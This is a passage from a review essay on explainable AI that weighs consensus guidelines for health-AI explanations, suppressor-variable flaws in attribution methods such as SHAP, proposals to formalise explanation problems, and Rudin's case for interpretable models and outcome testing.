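Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, asked what an explanation is in health AI and what makes one good. They collected possible answers from the literature and ran a two-round Delphi study with health professionals, AI developers and theorists such as psychologists and philosophers. Of the 135 people they invited, 39 took part, and only 18 answered both rounds. None of the 17 regulators they approached responded, and the researchers did not plan to include patients.

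In the first round, participants rated fragments of published definitions. Many found this close to impossible because the exercise assumed that one definition could serve everyone, while they said the definition depends on who needs the explanation and why. In response, the researchers defined an explanation more abstractly as "an output that assists the user to achieve his/her purpose". In the second round, 69% of participants rated their agreement with this definition at 5 or 6 out of 7.

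Participants also complained that the new wording was vague. One said it seemed not to distinguish an explanation from a prediction. This is right, because a diagnosis given without reasons is also an output that helps a doctor achieve a purpose. The researchers used these comments to write a third definition, which requires insight into how the model works and why it produced a particular output. This definition is clearly better, but the panel never voted on it, so the 69% measures support for a definition that the researchers later replaced.

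The panel found it easier to rate the attributes of a good explanation. The researchers classed an attribute as "important and critical" if at least 80% of participants rated it 5 or higher. Nine of the 18 attributes in the second round reached this level:

| Attribute | Rated 5 to 7 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose aware | 97% | Suits the purpose of the explanation |
| Comprehensible | 94% | Clear to the user |
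| Informative | 94% | Fills the gap in the user's knowledge |
| User aware | 91% | Suits the user's needs and abilities |
| Domain aware | 91% | Uses the terms of the medical field |
| Communicates uncertainty | 91% | Shows how certain the prediction is |
| Context aware | 88% | Relevant to the decision at hand |
| Faithful | 84% | Matches how the system turns inputs into outputs |
| Objective | 81% | Leaves little room for subjective reading |

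Four of the nine attributes mean that an explanation should suit its circumstances. This strongly supports the second position as a principle, but it does not establish which explanation suits which circumstances.

Faithfulness comes eighth on the panel's list, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues put it first. The order means little, since only 32 people took part in the second round and the gap between 84% and 91% is two people. More seriously, the panel removed only four of the 21 original attributes after the first round and none after the second, in which even the least popular scored 66%. A list on which nearly everything is desirable gives little help to a developer who has to trade one attribute against another, for instance because a full account of uncertainty takes longer to read.

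Some ratings also reflected feasibility as well as value. "Causal" received only 72%, partly because developers doubted that anyone could extract causal explanations from models that do not represent causes. Kyrimi and colleagues concluded that causality should be considered critical wherever it is achievable.

### More specific clinical guidance

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) give more detailed advice for clinical tools in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, which has 14 items for evaluating and reporting explanations. They based the checklist on recent papers and a qualitative study of ethical risks in clinical AI. The first item is to state what the explanations are for. Clinicians then rate the explanations on four-point scales for relevance, coherence with clinical reasoning, and actionability (how far an explanation helps someone decide what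 to do next). Other items include the stability of the explanations, bias in the model and known limitations.

CLIX-M shows that a guideline can be more specific when it is written for a particular user. For example, a patient's length of stay in hospital may help a model predict deterioration, but staff can do nothing about it. Brankovic and colleagues would therefore keep it in the model but show it to clinicians at most as optional context. They also advise that counterfactual explanations may be impractical in intensive care, where staff have little time or attention to spare, but could be useful for less urgent decisions. If the only purpose is to find faults in the model, the clinical ratings may not matter.

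The checklist also includes practical tests. A team can estimate how certain a ranking of important features is by recomputing it on repeated random samples of the data and reporting how much it varies. The clinical ratings have no general pass mark, because the threshold depends on the use.

The researchers call CLIX-M provisional. They still plan to run a Delphi process with a wider range of institutions, including companies and regulators, and to register CLIX-M with the EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines for health research. After that, they plan trials at several institutions. CLIX-M therefore has the specific content that FUTURE-AI lacks, but it does not yet have the consensus that supports FUTURE-AI.

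It also has no item, among its 14, that directly measures whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and its plans do not mention this gap. The "correctness" item compares explanations with a known right answer, such as the relevant regions of a scan, and the coherence item scores explanations higher when they match clinicians' reasoning. Both can measure plausibility instead of faithfulness.

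Jin, Li and colleagues (2023) deal with this better in their guidelines for medical imaging, which have five criteria. A team first chooses a form of explanation that doctors can understand and that is relevant to their work. It then looks for a method that is truthful to the model, quick to compute, and informatively plausible, meaning that its explanations look more reasonable when the model is right than when it is wrong. The researchers tested sixteen common heatmap methods on two clinical tasks and judged all of them insufficient for clinical use because they fell short on truthfulness and informative plausibility.

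This is the best example of the benefit expected from the second position. Fixing the user and task made the criteria specific enough for methods to fail them, whereas no method could fail FUTURE-AI's recommendation to choose a suitable approach. The result is a reason to reject some heatmaps, but it does not identify a method that hospitals should use instead. Brankovic and colleagues add that these guidelines apply only to imaging and do not assess effectiveness in real clinical work.

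### How much evidence each setting has

A guideline for one kind of user needs evidence from studies of that kind of user. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases, screened 8,226 records and found 82 qualifying studies. It included only studies with a working AI model and computer-generated explanations. It excluded studies in which a person played the part of the AI and studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who had to assess breast cancer predictions. The remaining studies are therefore more direct evidence about medicine than most XAI experiments.

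The studies were small, with 34.5 participants on average, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Feature importance was by far the most common type of explanation, appearing in 58 studies. Only four studies explicitly compared different explanation methods. The other 78 could show how people responded to a system with explanations, but they were not designed to show that one method was better than another, even though some used several methods in one system.

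The evidence is also uneven across users and purposes. Fifty studies looked at decision support, three at improving a model and one at auditing a model. Only three examined how people with experience of a particular health condition interacted with explanations, so a guideline on explanations for patients would have very little evidence behind it. Even for doctors, there are far fewer studies in each medical field. Ten of the decision-support studies concerned cancer imaging and seven concerned emergency medicine.

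Every detail that makes a guideline more relevant also reduces the number of studies behind it, which is a serious problem for the second position. The review sorts studies by six purposes, seven types of data and five types of explanation, giving 210 possible combinations. Even if each of the 82 studies had covered a different combination, more than half would have no study. Many combinations are of no practical interest, and some findings surely carry over from one to another. But supporters of narrow guidelines need to say which ones do, and the literature has few of the comparisons between settings needed to tell.

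Researchers have not agreed on what to measure either. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report that most papers concentrate on understanding, trust and performance, that definitions differ, and that attempts at a unified framework have not produced a consensus. They propose guidelines for choosing what to measure according to the system and its users. This fits the second position well, but it is advice on how to run future studies, a more modest aim than advising a hospital on which explanations to show.

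### Agreement through abstraction

In both FUTURE-AI and the study by Kyrimi and colleagues, when experts objected to something specific, the organisers moved to something more general, and agreement followed. Critics can argue that such agreement is little evidence that the experts agree on what to do.

A high percentage of agreement can reflect how much a guideline's wording leaves open. If a third of a panel favoured heatmaps, a third favoured showing similar past cases, and a third favoured no explanation, "Show a heatmap" would fail any reasonable vote. But "Choose a suitable approach together with users" could pass unanimously without anyone changing their mind, because each member would expect users to share their own preference.

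Using a Delphi process does not answer this objection. According to *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings*, healthcare researchers use the technique when evidence is limited, inadequate or contradictory, so a Delphi consensus is often a sign that the evidence was weak. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* adds that "consensus" has no agreed definition, and cites an earlier review in which most Delphi studies had no formal criterion for it. The under 5% disagreement for FUTURE-AI and the 69% in the study by Kyrimi and colleagues are therefore not on a common scale.

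Still, making a statement more general is sometimes right. If no explanation method has proved better than the others, endorsing one would mislead readers, and FUTURE-AI's members were right to refuse. Some of their other changes made the text clearer, such as replacing "diverse, heterogeneous data" with "representative data" because many found "heterogeneous" ambiguous.

The change of scope is harder to defend as a gain in precision. The organisers widened the guideline from medical imaging to all of healthcare because they realised that most of the recommendations held there too. This is unsurprising for data privacy, since scans and blood tests both need protection, but it suggests that the recommendations on explanations no longer contained much that was specific to imaging. A heatmap laid over a scan can mislead people in different ways from a ranking of blood test results, and advice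 that applies equally to both is unlikely to address either in detail.

A supporter of the second position could reply that FUTURE-AI is therefore a poor test of it. The panel limited its guidelines to healthcare, but that still includes surgeons, patients and hospital managers, whose tasks range from planning an operation to scheduling staff. It would not be surprising if experts could agree only on general advice for such a wide range of users and tasks.

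One part of the study by Kyrimi and colleagues supports this reply. Participants saw two medical cases, each with two explanations that differed in content and complexity, and chose the explanation they preferred. In one case 88% chose the same explanation, and in the other 72% did. Participants had struggled to define an explanation in general, so this result suggests that experts agree more easily when they have a specific case in front of them. But choosing between two options is much easier than designing an explanation or choosing among many, and the exercise did not test whether the preferred explanations would lead to better decisions.

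The other defence of abstract guidelines is that agreed questions are useful even without agreed answers. A team that has to ask whether its tool needs explanations may discover that it does not. Others have already used FUTURE-AI in this way. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 guide for the specialists who carry out ultrasound scans, finds that several of FUTURE-AI's practices translate "almost verbatim" into these specialists' duties. It lists quality control, information about uncertainty, regular audits, logging and training, but not explaining the model's outputs. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide to imaging of the teeth, jaws and face, treats FUTURE-AI mainly as a way to anticipate future requirements, because evidence from clinical use in that field is still limited.

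Guidelines that start from a stated user and purpose also need to specify which purposes are acceptable. Kyrimi and colleagues list increasing trust in a model's recommendation as one possible purpose of an explanation. A company could state this as its purpose, consult its users, and select the explanation they found most persuasive. It would have followed the guidelines, and its product might be more dangerous as a result. A guideline could instead require, for instance, that an explanation help doctors notice when the model is wrong.

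Researchers can test whether agreed questions improve AI tools. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a 2026 checklist for AI in palliative care, proposes a way to do this. After a Delphi study, two people would independently apply the checklist to each of at least twenty tools, to see whether their judgements agree. Later studies would measure whether reporting becomes more complete and whether developers change their design decisions, which the plan calls "the outcome that matters most". Researchers could test guidelines on explanations the same way. A guideline does not help doctors if it only leads a team to add a paragraph justifying a heatmap that it was going to show them anyway.

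## The case for defining the problem before issuing guidelines

A team can't justify its heatmap without knowing what would make it correct. Supporters of the third position argue that nobody has settled this for the most popular explanation methods, and that asking users which explanations they prefer cannot settle it. They want researchers to state what question each method answers before anyone advises a hospital or a bank on which one to use.

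*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from what people want to do with explanations: find faults in a model or its training data, discover new relationships in science, and identify things to change, such as a patient's medication. It argues that the inventors of popular methods began with an algorithm, ran it on selected examples and pointed out that the results looked useful, without first defining any of these tasks precisely.

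LIME is one of their examples. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that a doctor could use it to decide whether to trust a flu prediction, but they did not define which symptoms LIME should highlight. Whatever it highlights therefore counts as important, and no output can be incorrect. Researchers have instead tested secondary properties such as stability, or proposed axioms, such as one requiring a score of zero for any feature the model ignores. An axiom like this can expose a bad method, but many different sets of scores satisfy it.

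Haufe and colleagues conclude that advice on which method to use has no basis yet. They criticise existing guidance, including a pre-standard from the German standards body DIN, as too abstract to give concrete rules for particular uses. Their argument could also explain why the FUTURE-AI panel was reluctant to name methods, since it could not have used evidence to identify the right method when nobody had defined what makes a method right.

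LIME and SHAP each solve a stated mathematical problem, so the claim that these methods lack a defined problem is somewhat overstated. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes the gap more accurately. It treats an explanation as a statistic that summarizes a complicated function, much as an average summarizes a dataset. A statistic is useful if people know which ordinary question it answers. Counterfactual explanations meet this condition because they answer "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Feature attributions are supposed to answer "Which features are important?", but different methods give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. The link between the formula and the user's question is missing, and a guideline on choosing methods needs that link, so the case for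 defining the problem first still holds.

### An important input that carries no information

Imagine a microphone that records a singer plus traffic noise, and a second microphone in the street that records only the traffic. Call the singer's signal *z* and the noise *d*, and suppose that the two are independent. The recordings are

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

and a model has to recover *z*. The best model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which removes the noise completely. The second microphone is essential to this model, although its recording on its own contains no information about the singer. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input.

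Suppose *z* is 2 and *d* is 5. The microphones read 7 and 5, and the model correctly outputs 2. If an attribution method compares each input with a baseline of zero, the first microphone scores +7 and the second −5. Someone who reads these scores as evidence would conclude that the street recording was strong evidence for a lower value of *z*. A moment later the singer hasn't changed, so *z* is still 2, but *d* is −5 and the microphones read −3 and −5. The scores are now −3 and +5, and the street recording seems to be the only evidence for a higher value of *z*.

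*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar problem with two inputs and finds that most of the methods studied give the suppressor a non-zero score when the noise in the two inputs is correlated. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations among the methods with this behaviour. Interpretable models have the same problem, because someone who can see the weights 1 and −1 in the microphone model can still misinterpret them in the same way.

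The common faithfulness test of removing a high-scoring input also misses the problem. Removing the second microphone changes the model's output from 2 to 7, so the test confirms that the input was important.

Suppressors can easily arise in medicine. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects for age, so an attribution method may rank age as important. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In a simplified formula, glucose starts at 85, diabetes adds 40, and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4. A reading of 125 could therefore mean diabetes and no breakfast, or no diabetes and 100 grams of carbohydrate. A large breakfast makes diabetes a less likely explanation of the reading, so SHAP counts carbohydrates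 as evidence against diabetes. A patient who saw this might think that large breakfasts protect against the disease.

It is unclear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) states that the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. The examples prove that a common reading of attribution scores is not valid in general, but they do not prove that most published heatmaps mislead people.

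### Right about the model or right about the world

One objection is that the attribution is correct, because the model does use the second microphone and an explanation of the model should report this. On this view, the reader mistook a fact about the model for a fact about the singer.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that both kinds of fact are legitimate targets and that each needs its own version of SHAP. The interventional version fills in unknown features with typical values, regardless of the known features. The observational version uses the known features to predict the unknown ones.

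Chen and colleagues compared the interventional and observational versions on a model of loan defaults. They took the features that each version ranked highest for an applicant, set them to average values, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional version, which credits only features that the model uses. They then simulated patients whose response to a drug depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational version recovered more of the 40, because it shares credit among correlated genes even if the model used only one of them. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had argued that the interventional version is simply the right one, but the gene experiment suggests that the right version depends on the question.

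The observational version still has the suppressor problem. If the singer's signal and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the scores of +7 and −5 become +2.75 and −0.75, so the second microphone still gets a nonzero score.

In reply to the objection, Haufe and colleagues argue that many users are asking about the world. The doctor wants to know whether the highlighted symptoms are signs of flu. A regulator who sees that a hiring model gives weight to sex wants to know whether the model favours one sex. Attribution scores alone don't distinguish this from a model that uses the feature to remove the influence of sex from another input. Deleting the feature would be sensible in the first case but could introduce bias in the second.

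This reply is convincing for doctors and regulators, but Haufe and colleagues take it too far. They say that all three of their purposes, including finding faults in a model, require the "statistical association property", which means that a feature may receive a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. But an engineer responsible for the microphones needs an explanation that reports the model's dependence on the second microphone, because the output will contain all the traffic noise if that microphone breaks.

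Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, take a position between the two sides. They list "XAI methods can be wrong" among eight misconceptions, arguing that each method correctly describes one aspect of the model but leaves out others. But they also say the outputs are very hard to interpret, and they doubt that probing a model with unrealistic inputs tells people much about it. For example, setting the second microphone to zero while the first still reads 7 tests the model on a singer with a signal of 7, which may never occur.

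Experimental evidence also suggests that some attributions are a poor guide even to the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of each had the watermark, which made it uninformative. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version came to rely on the watermark. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on pictures where it was no longer informative.

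The researchers then applied five attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. The watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance whichever way the network had been trained. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the watermark should have stood out much more for networks that learned to use it as a clue. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether it had been a clue or useless during training explained at most 3%. The researchers also reversed the number coding of the colours, which leaves the picture unchanged. For three of the five methods, the watermark then mostly lowered the area's importance instead of raising it.

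Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, with the methods' default settings. The heatmaps may be less wrong than they look, since a network trained on images with useless watermarks might still process those pixels to ignore them. But a developer checking whether a network has learned a shortcut would see almost the same heatmap whether it had or not, so in this experiment it was not safe to describe the methods as "right about the model".

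### What a precise definition can and cannot fix

Haufe and colleagues propose reversing the order of work. Researchers would first find out what users need to know, turn that need into a formal problem, and only then design a method. They would analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and finally improve secondary qualities such as stability.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) shows what defining the problem first can achieve. Its method, PatternLocal, aims to explain a prediction without crediting suppressors. It starts with the weights of the simple model that LIME or a similar method fits around one case, then uses real data near that case to measure how closely each input varies with the simple model's output. In the microphone example, the output is *z*, and the street recording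 scores zero because it doesn't vary with *z*. That score is right for someone who asks about the singer, but it would do serious harm if it led the engineer to remove the second microphone.

Formal definitions can also be wrong. Suppose two fair coins each count as +1 or −1 and the target is their product. Neither coin alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it exactly. The statistical association property, read literally, forbids giving either coin any importance. Martin and Haufe use a similar example to show that considering one feature at a time is not enough. They propose a version of SHAP that treats the other features as if someone had set their values rather than observed them. This version correctly gives carbohydrates no importance in the diabetes example, but it requires the analyst to know which variables cause which, and in general nobody can work that out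 from the data alone.

This requirement limits what formalization can achieve. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that finding the real-world changes that would reverse a decision generally requires complete knowledge of the causes involved, which people rarely have. A guideline can still use this result to warn the bank against promising applicants that following a counterfactual will make them more likely to repay. But the bank then has a warning in place of advice, and it still has to choose an explanation.

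Mathematics can't establish that a formal definition captures what users meant, either. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that teams from several disciplines and professions seek consensus on the definitions. Their programme therefore depends on expert agreement, as FUTURE-AI did, but the experts would be agreeing on definitions specific enough to test.

Even a good definition doesn't ensure that people read the result correctly. Bordt and colleagues cite the p-value, which measures how surprising a study's data would be if there were no real effect. It has had an exact definition for decades, yet scientists still often mistake it for the probability that there is no effect. Bordt and colleagues expect most explanation methods to be useful mainly to people with training in data science. If they are right, a formally correct explanation may still be unsuitable for a loan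 applicant.

### What researchers publish and what practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their two surveys. Of the 617 conference papers, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% formally defined what explainability should achieve, and 11% included a user study, while 56% tested faithfulness.

These figures are rough. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's classifications by hand and agreed with 22. An error rate of 12% would be as large as the share of papers with definitions or the share with user studies. The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When the researchers repeated the exercise on papers from one computer vision and one language conference, about 19% to 20% had user studies, but formal definitions were even rarer, at 0% and 4%, so the shortage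 of definitions is probably real. The 77% is harder to interpret without a comparison to other areas of machine learning, where new methods may be just as dominant.

In the survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, the most common reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) and that it was popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% cited rigorous research. Respondents who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques.

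Respondents varied as much in how they checked explanations. The survey allowed several answers, and 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 38.2% had run sanity checks, 35.3% had used a metric and 11.8% had done a user study. Eight of the 34 had not checked correctness, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Matching expectations makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful. Understanding patterns in data was a goal for 58.8% of respondents, slightly more than the 52.9% who wanted to debug or improve a model. Many respondents were therefore using explanations to learn about the world, the purpose for which suppressors are most misleading.

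Most respondents were nonetheless satisfied. Of those surveyed, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly, 32.4% said they had helped moderately, and only one person said they had not helped at all. This satisfaction is weak evidence that the explanations were correct, because 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. These limits weaken the case a supporter of immediate guidelines could make from the survey, that the methods work well enough without formal foundations.

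The sample is too small for precise percentages. It also provides little evidence about banks or hospitals, because 70.6% of the respondents worked in academia and only six people worked in industry. Only three respondents wanted explanations to comply with regulations, although legal duties are one of the main reasons for writing guidelines.

### A checklist and the objections to it

Moshkovitz and colleagues end with a checklist of five questions for papers on explanation methods:

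- Does the paper define precisely what the explanation should achieve, and for whom?
- Could an experiment show that its main claim is false?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the stated aim, instead of relying on attractive pictures?
- Does it describe a concrete use, and not just a vague benefit such as trust?
- Does it test the explanations with people in the intended setting, or with a substitute that others have validated for the task?

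This is also a guideline, but it tells researchers what to show rather than telling practitioners what to use. The researchers say that existing work has met each requirement separately, although perhaps no single paper has met all five. They want conferences to give as much credit for defining a problem or designing a good test as for inventing a method, but they don't ask anyone to stop inventing methods.

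Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three objections. One is that existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on, so researchers should discard them and explore new ideas. They answer that foundations can be clear goals and tests rather than theorems about old methods, and that these would apply to future methods as well. This is a good answer, because without such tests nobody could tell which ideas to discard.

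Another objection is that quick, informal work helps practitioners sooner. Those who want to define the problem first reply that neglecting principles is shortsighted and that a shared framework could prevent years of wasted effort. That forecast may prove correct, but a future framework doesn't help a bank that has to explain refused loans this year.

The last objection is that theory often follows practice. Engineers built successful neural networks long before anyone could explain why they worked. In their strongest reply, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers could measure neural networks' success from the start and see which designs were better, whereas research on explanations has no comparable measure of progress. Users' reports that a method helped are some evidence of progress, but nobody can use them to tell whether one of the 16 attribution techniques is better than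 another.

Freiesleben and König agree that a method should start with a purpose, but they deny that every paper needs a study with people. They argue that researchers must first settle the conceptual question of what counts as an explanation of something, and that experiments can then show which explanations suit a particular person. They also ask inventors of methods to supply instructions covering what a high, low or negative score means, how the settings affect it, and when another method would be better.

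Some of this advice is specific enough to adopt now. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, endorses an earlier recommendation that any paper reporting SHAP-style scores should name the version used, since at least four exist. This takes one sentence, and the two experiments by Chen and colleagues show why readers need it.

Stating the purpose can also change the content of an explanation. Freiesleben and König give the example of a counterfactual involving a person's age. If the aim is to help a refused applicant succeed next time, the bank should leave age out because the applicant can't change it. If the aim is to let the applicant contest the decision, age may be the most important thing to include because it could reveal discrimination. A guideline that only recommended counterfactual explanations would let the bank omit age in either case.

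## The case for interpretable models or outcome testing instead

If a bank decided on loans by a short list of published rules, a refused applicant could read them and see how age affected the decision. The bank would not have to choose between a counterfactual that mentions age and one that leaves it out. Cynthia Rudin, whose essay several reviews cite when they prefer interpretable models, thinks organisations should work this way whenever a decision can seriously harm someone. Other sceptics are less concerned with whether anyone can read the model. They want hospitals to test whether it gets diagnoses right and whether patients do better, as they would with a drug. Both groups would say that organisations should do these things instead of choosing post-hoc explanations, even with a careful guideline.

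### Why Rudin rejects post-hoc explanations

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of a black box model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched what the model computes would be the model in readable form, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a judge or doctor usually can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

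An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and age and criminal history correlate with race. Race could therefore have captured effects of age and criminal history that the linear model missed, even if COMPAS never used race.

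The dilemma is strongest against methods like LIME, which fit a second model to the original, and weaker against explanations that don't imitate the model. A counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" can be exactly true of a model, and the bank would still need the model. Rudin has other objections to counterfactuals, for instance that they don't help a decision-maker take account of facts outside the database. These are reasons to think counterfactuals leave too much out, but an incomplete explanation can still be true.

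### Whether simple models are less accurate

Rudin's alternative is attractive only if readable models predict well enough. Her essay calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and gives a striking example. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules *f* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

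where *n* is the number of training cases, the size is the number of rules and λ sets the price of each rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

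The comparison is embarrassing for the courts that pay for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. Her work on New York's electricity grid is more relevant. When her team tried to predict failures, the algorithms they compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing algorithms did.

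*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why simple models should often perform about as well as complicated ones. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to mean that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. When outcomes are partly random, as arrests and loan defaults are, a very flexible model fits accidents in its training data and does worse on new cases. The analyst therefore has to restrict it to simpler forms, and many models of these forms perform about equally well. Each good model also has a neighbourhood of models that make nearly the same predictions. If simple models can closely approximate complicated ones, every neighbourhood contains a simple model. So if four neighbourhoods fit inside the set of good models without overlapping, at least four simple models are good too.

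The argument applies to noisy data, and even there it predicts only that a good simple model probably exists, without guaranteeing one for any particular dataset. Labels in image recognition are hardly random, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate there and in language.

Experiments mostly support a modest version of the claim that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single decision tree with about five levels of questions often performs about as well as a boosted tree model, which combines many trees and is much harder to read. It also describes a competition whose organisers believed that no model of their data could be both accurate and interpretable, although such models turned out to exist. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with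 Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that generalised additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. These models add up a separate curve for each feature, so a reader can see, for example, that risk falls with age and then levels off. They lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features.

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of competitor, make the claim harder to defend. These are large networks trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. In tests by *TabTune* (2025), they typically beat boosted trees by two to four percentage points, and one family also gave more reliable probabilities. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found no significant difference, but it used only four datasets, too few to detect a gain of that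 size reliably. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), an early study of what happens inside such models, found some interpretable structure but notes that very little is known about how they reach their predictions.

Rudin's 2025 remark that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems now looks too strong. But neither *TabTune* nor the four-dataset study compared the best interpretable model with the best black box, because boosted trees are also hard to interpret. For a bank that handles 10,000 applications a year, two percentage points of accuracy would mean 200 more correct predictions. That gain is worth something, but a bank can't tell from published averages alone whether it would get it.

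Rudin makes two proposals. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A guideline could adopt the weaker proposal now, even though it is uncertain how well interpretable methods will perform, because it only requires organisations to measure and report their accuracy.

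Building interpretable models would still take effort. Finding the best small model is a hard computational problem, domain experts have to decide what counts as readable, and many organisations have no analysts trained to do this work. Rudin thinks the effort is small compared with the harm of a flawed parole decision. That is probably true for courts and large hospitals, but less obviously so for a clinic with one data analyst.

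The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for interpretable models. If many rule lists are equally accurate, one may refuse a loan applicant whom another would accept. The bank can truthfully state which list it used, but it can't claim that the data supported only that list. Rudin, however, would not use a single model to learn about causes and recommends separate methods for that.

### Testing outcomes as with a drug

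Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Trials justified the use of these drugs, while plausible theories about the body have led doctors to treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, insisting on an explanation when it reduces accuracy could harm patients and bring them little benefit. His view conflicts with Rudin's whenever the interpretable model is less accurate.

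*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) criticises explanations of single cases. A heatmap over a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia might highlight part of the lung, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to the cloudy patch that a radiologist would look for, the edge of the heart or some texture with no medical meaning. Doctors tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used, so the heatmap can reassure them without justification. Rudin makes a similar point with a picture of a dog, where the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute".

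Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation methods can help developers study a model as a whole. But they would rely on thorough validation, including tests on data from other hospitals, to keep patients safe. Ghassemi also co-authored FUTURE-AI, which likewise calls for clinical evaluation but accepts a role for explanations.

The comparison with drugs has limits. One successful trial is weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, because a tablet has the same composition in every hospital, while a model can become less accurate when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Outcomes can also be missing. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it is hard to test the refusals, which are the decisions applicants most want to dispute.

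A dangerous prediction can look accurate on historical data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes pneumonia records from which models learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. More records of the same kind would have supported the prediction, but some of these patients could have died if a hospital had used it to send them home. The researchers found the problem by reading an interpretable model, whereas a prospective trial, in which doctors act on the predictions, might have exposed it after patients had come to harm.

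Rudin mentions a neural network that learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which identified the type of machine and not the disease. Tests at other hospitals can show that such a network performs badly, but not why. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this flaw. Her concession supports a limited use for heatmaps, which is to suggest possible flaws for developers to check. Ghassemi and colleagues accept roughly the same use.

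### Contesting a single decision

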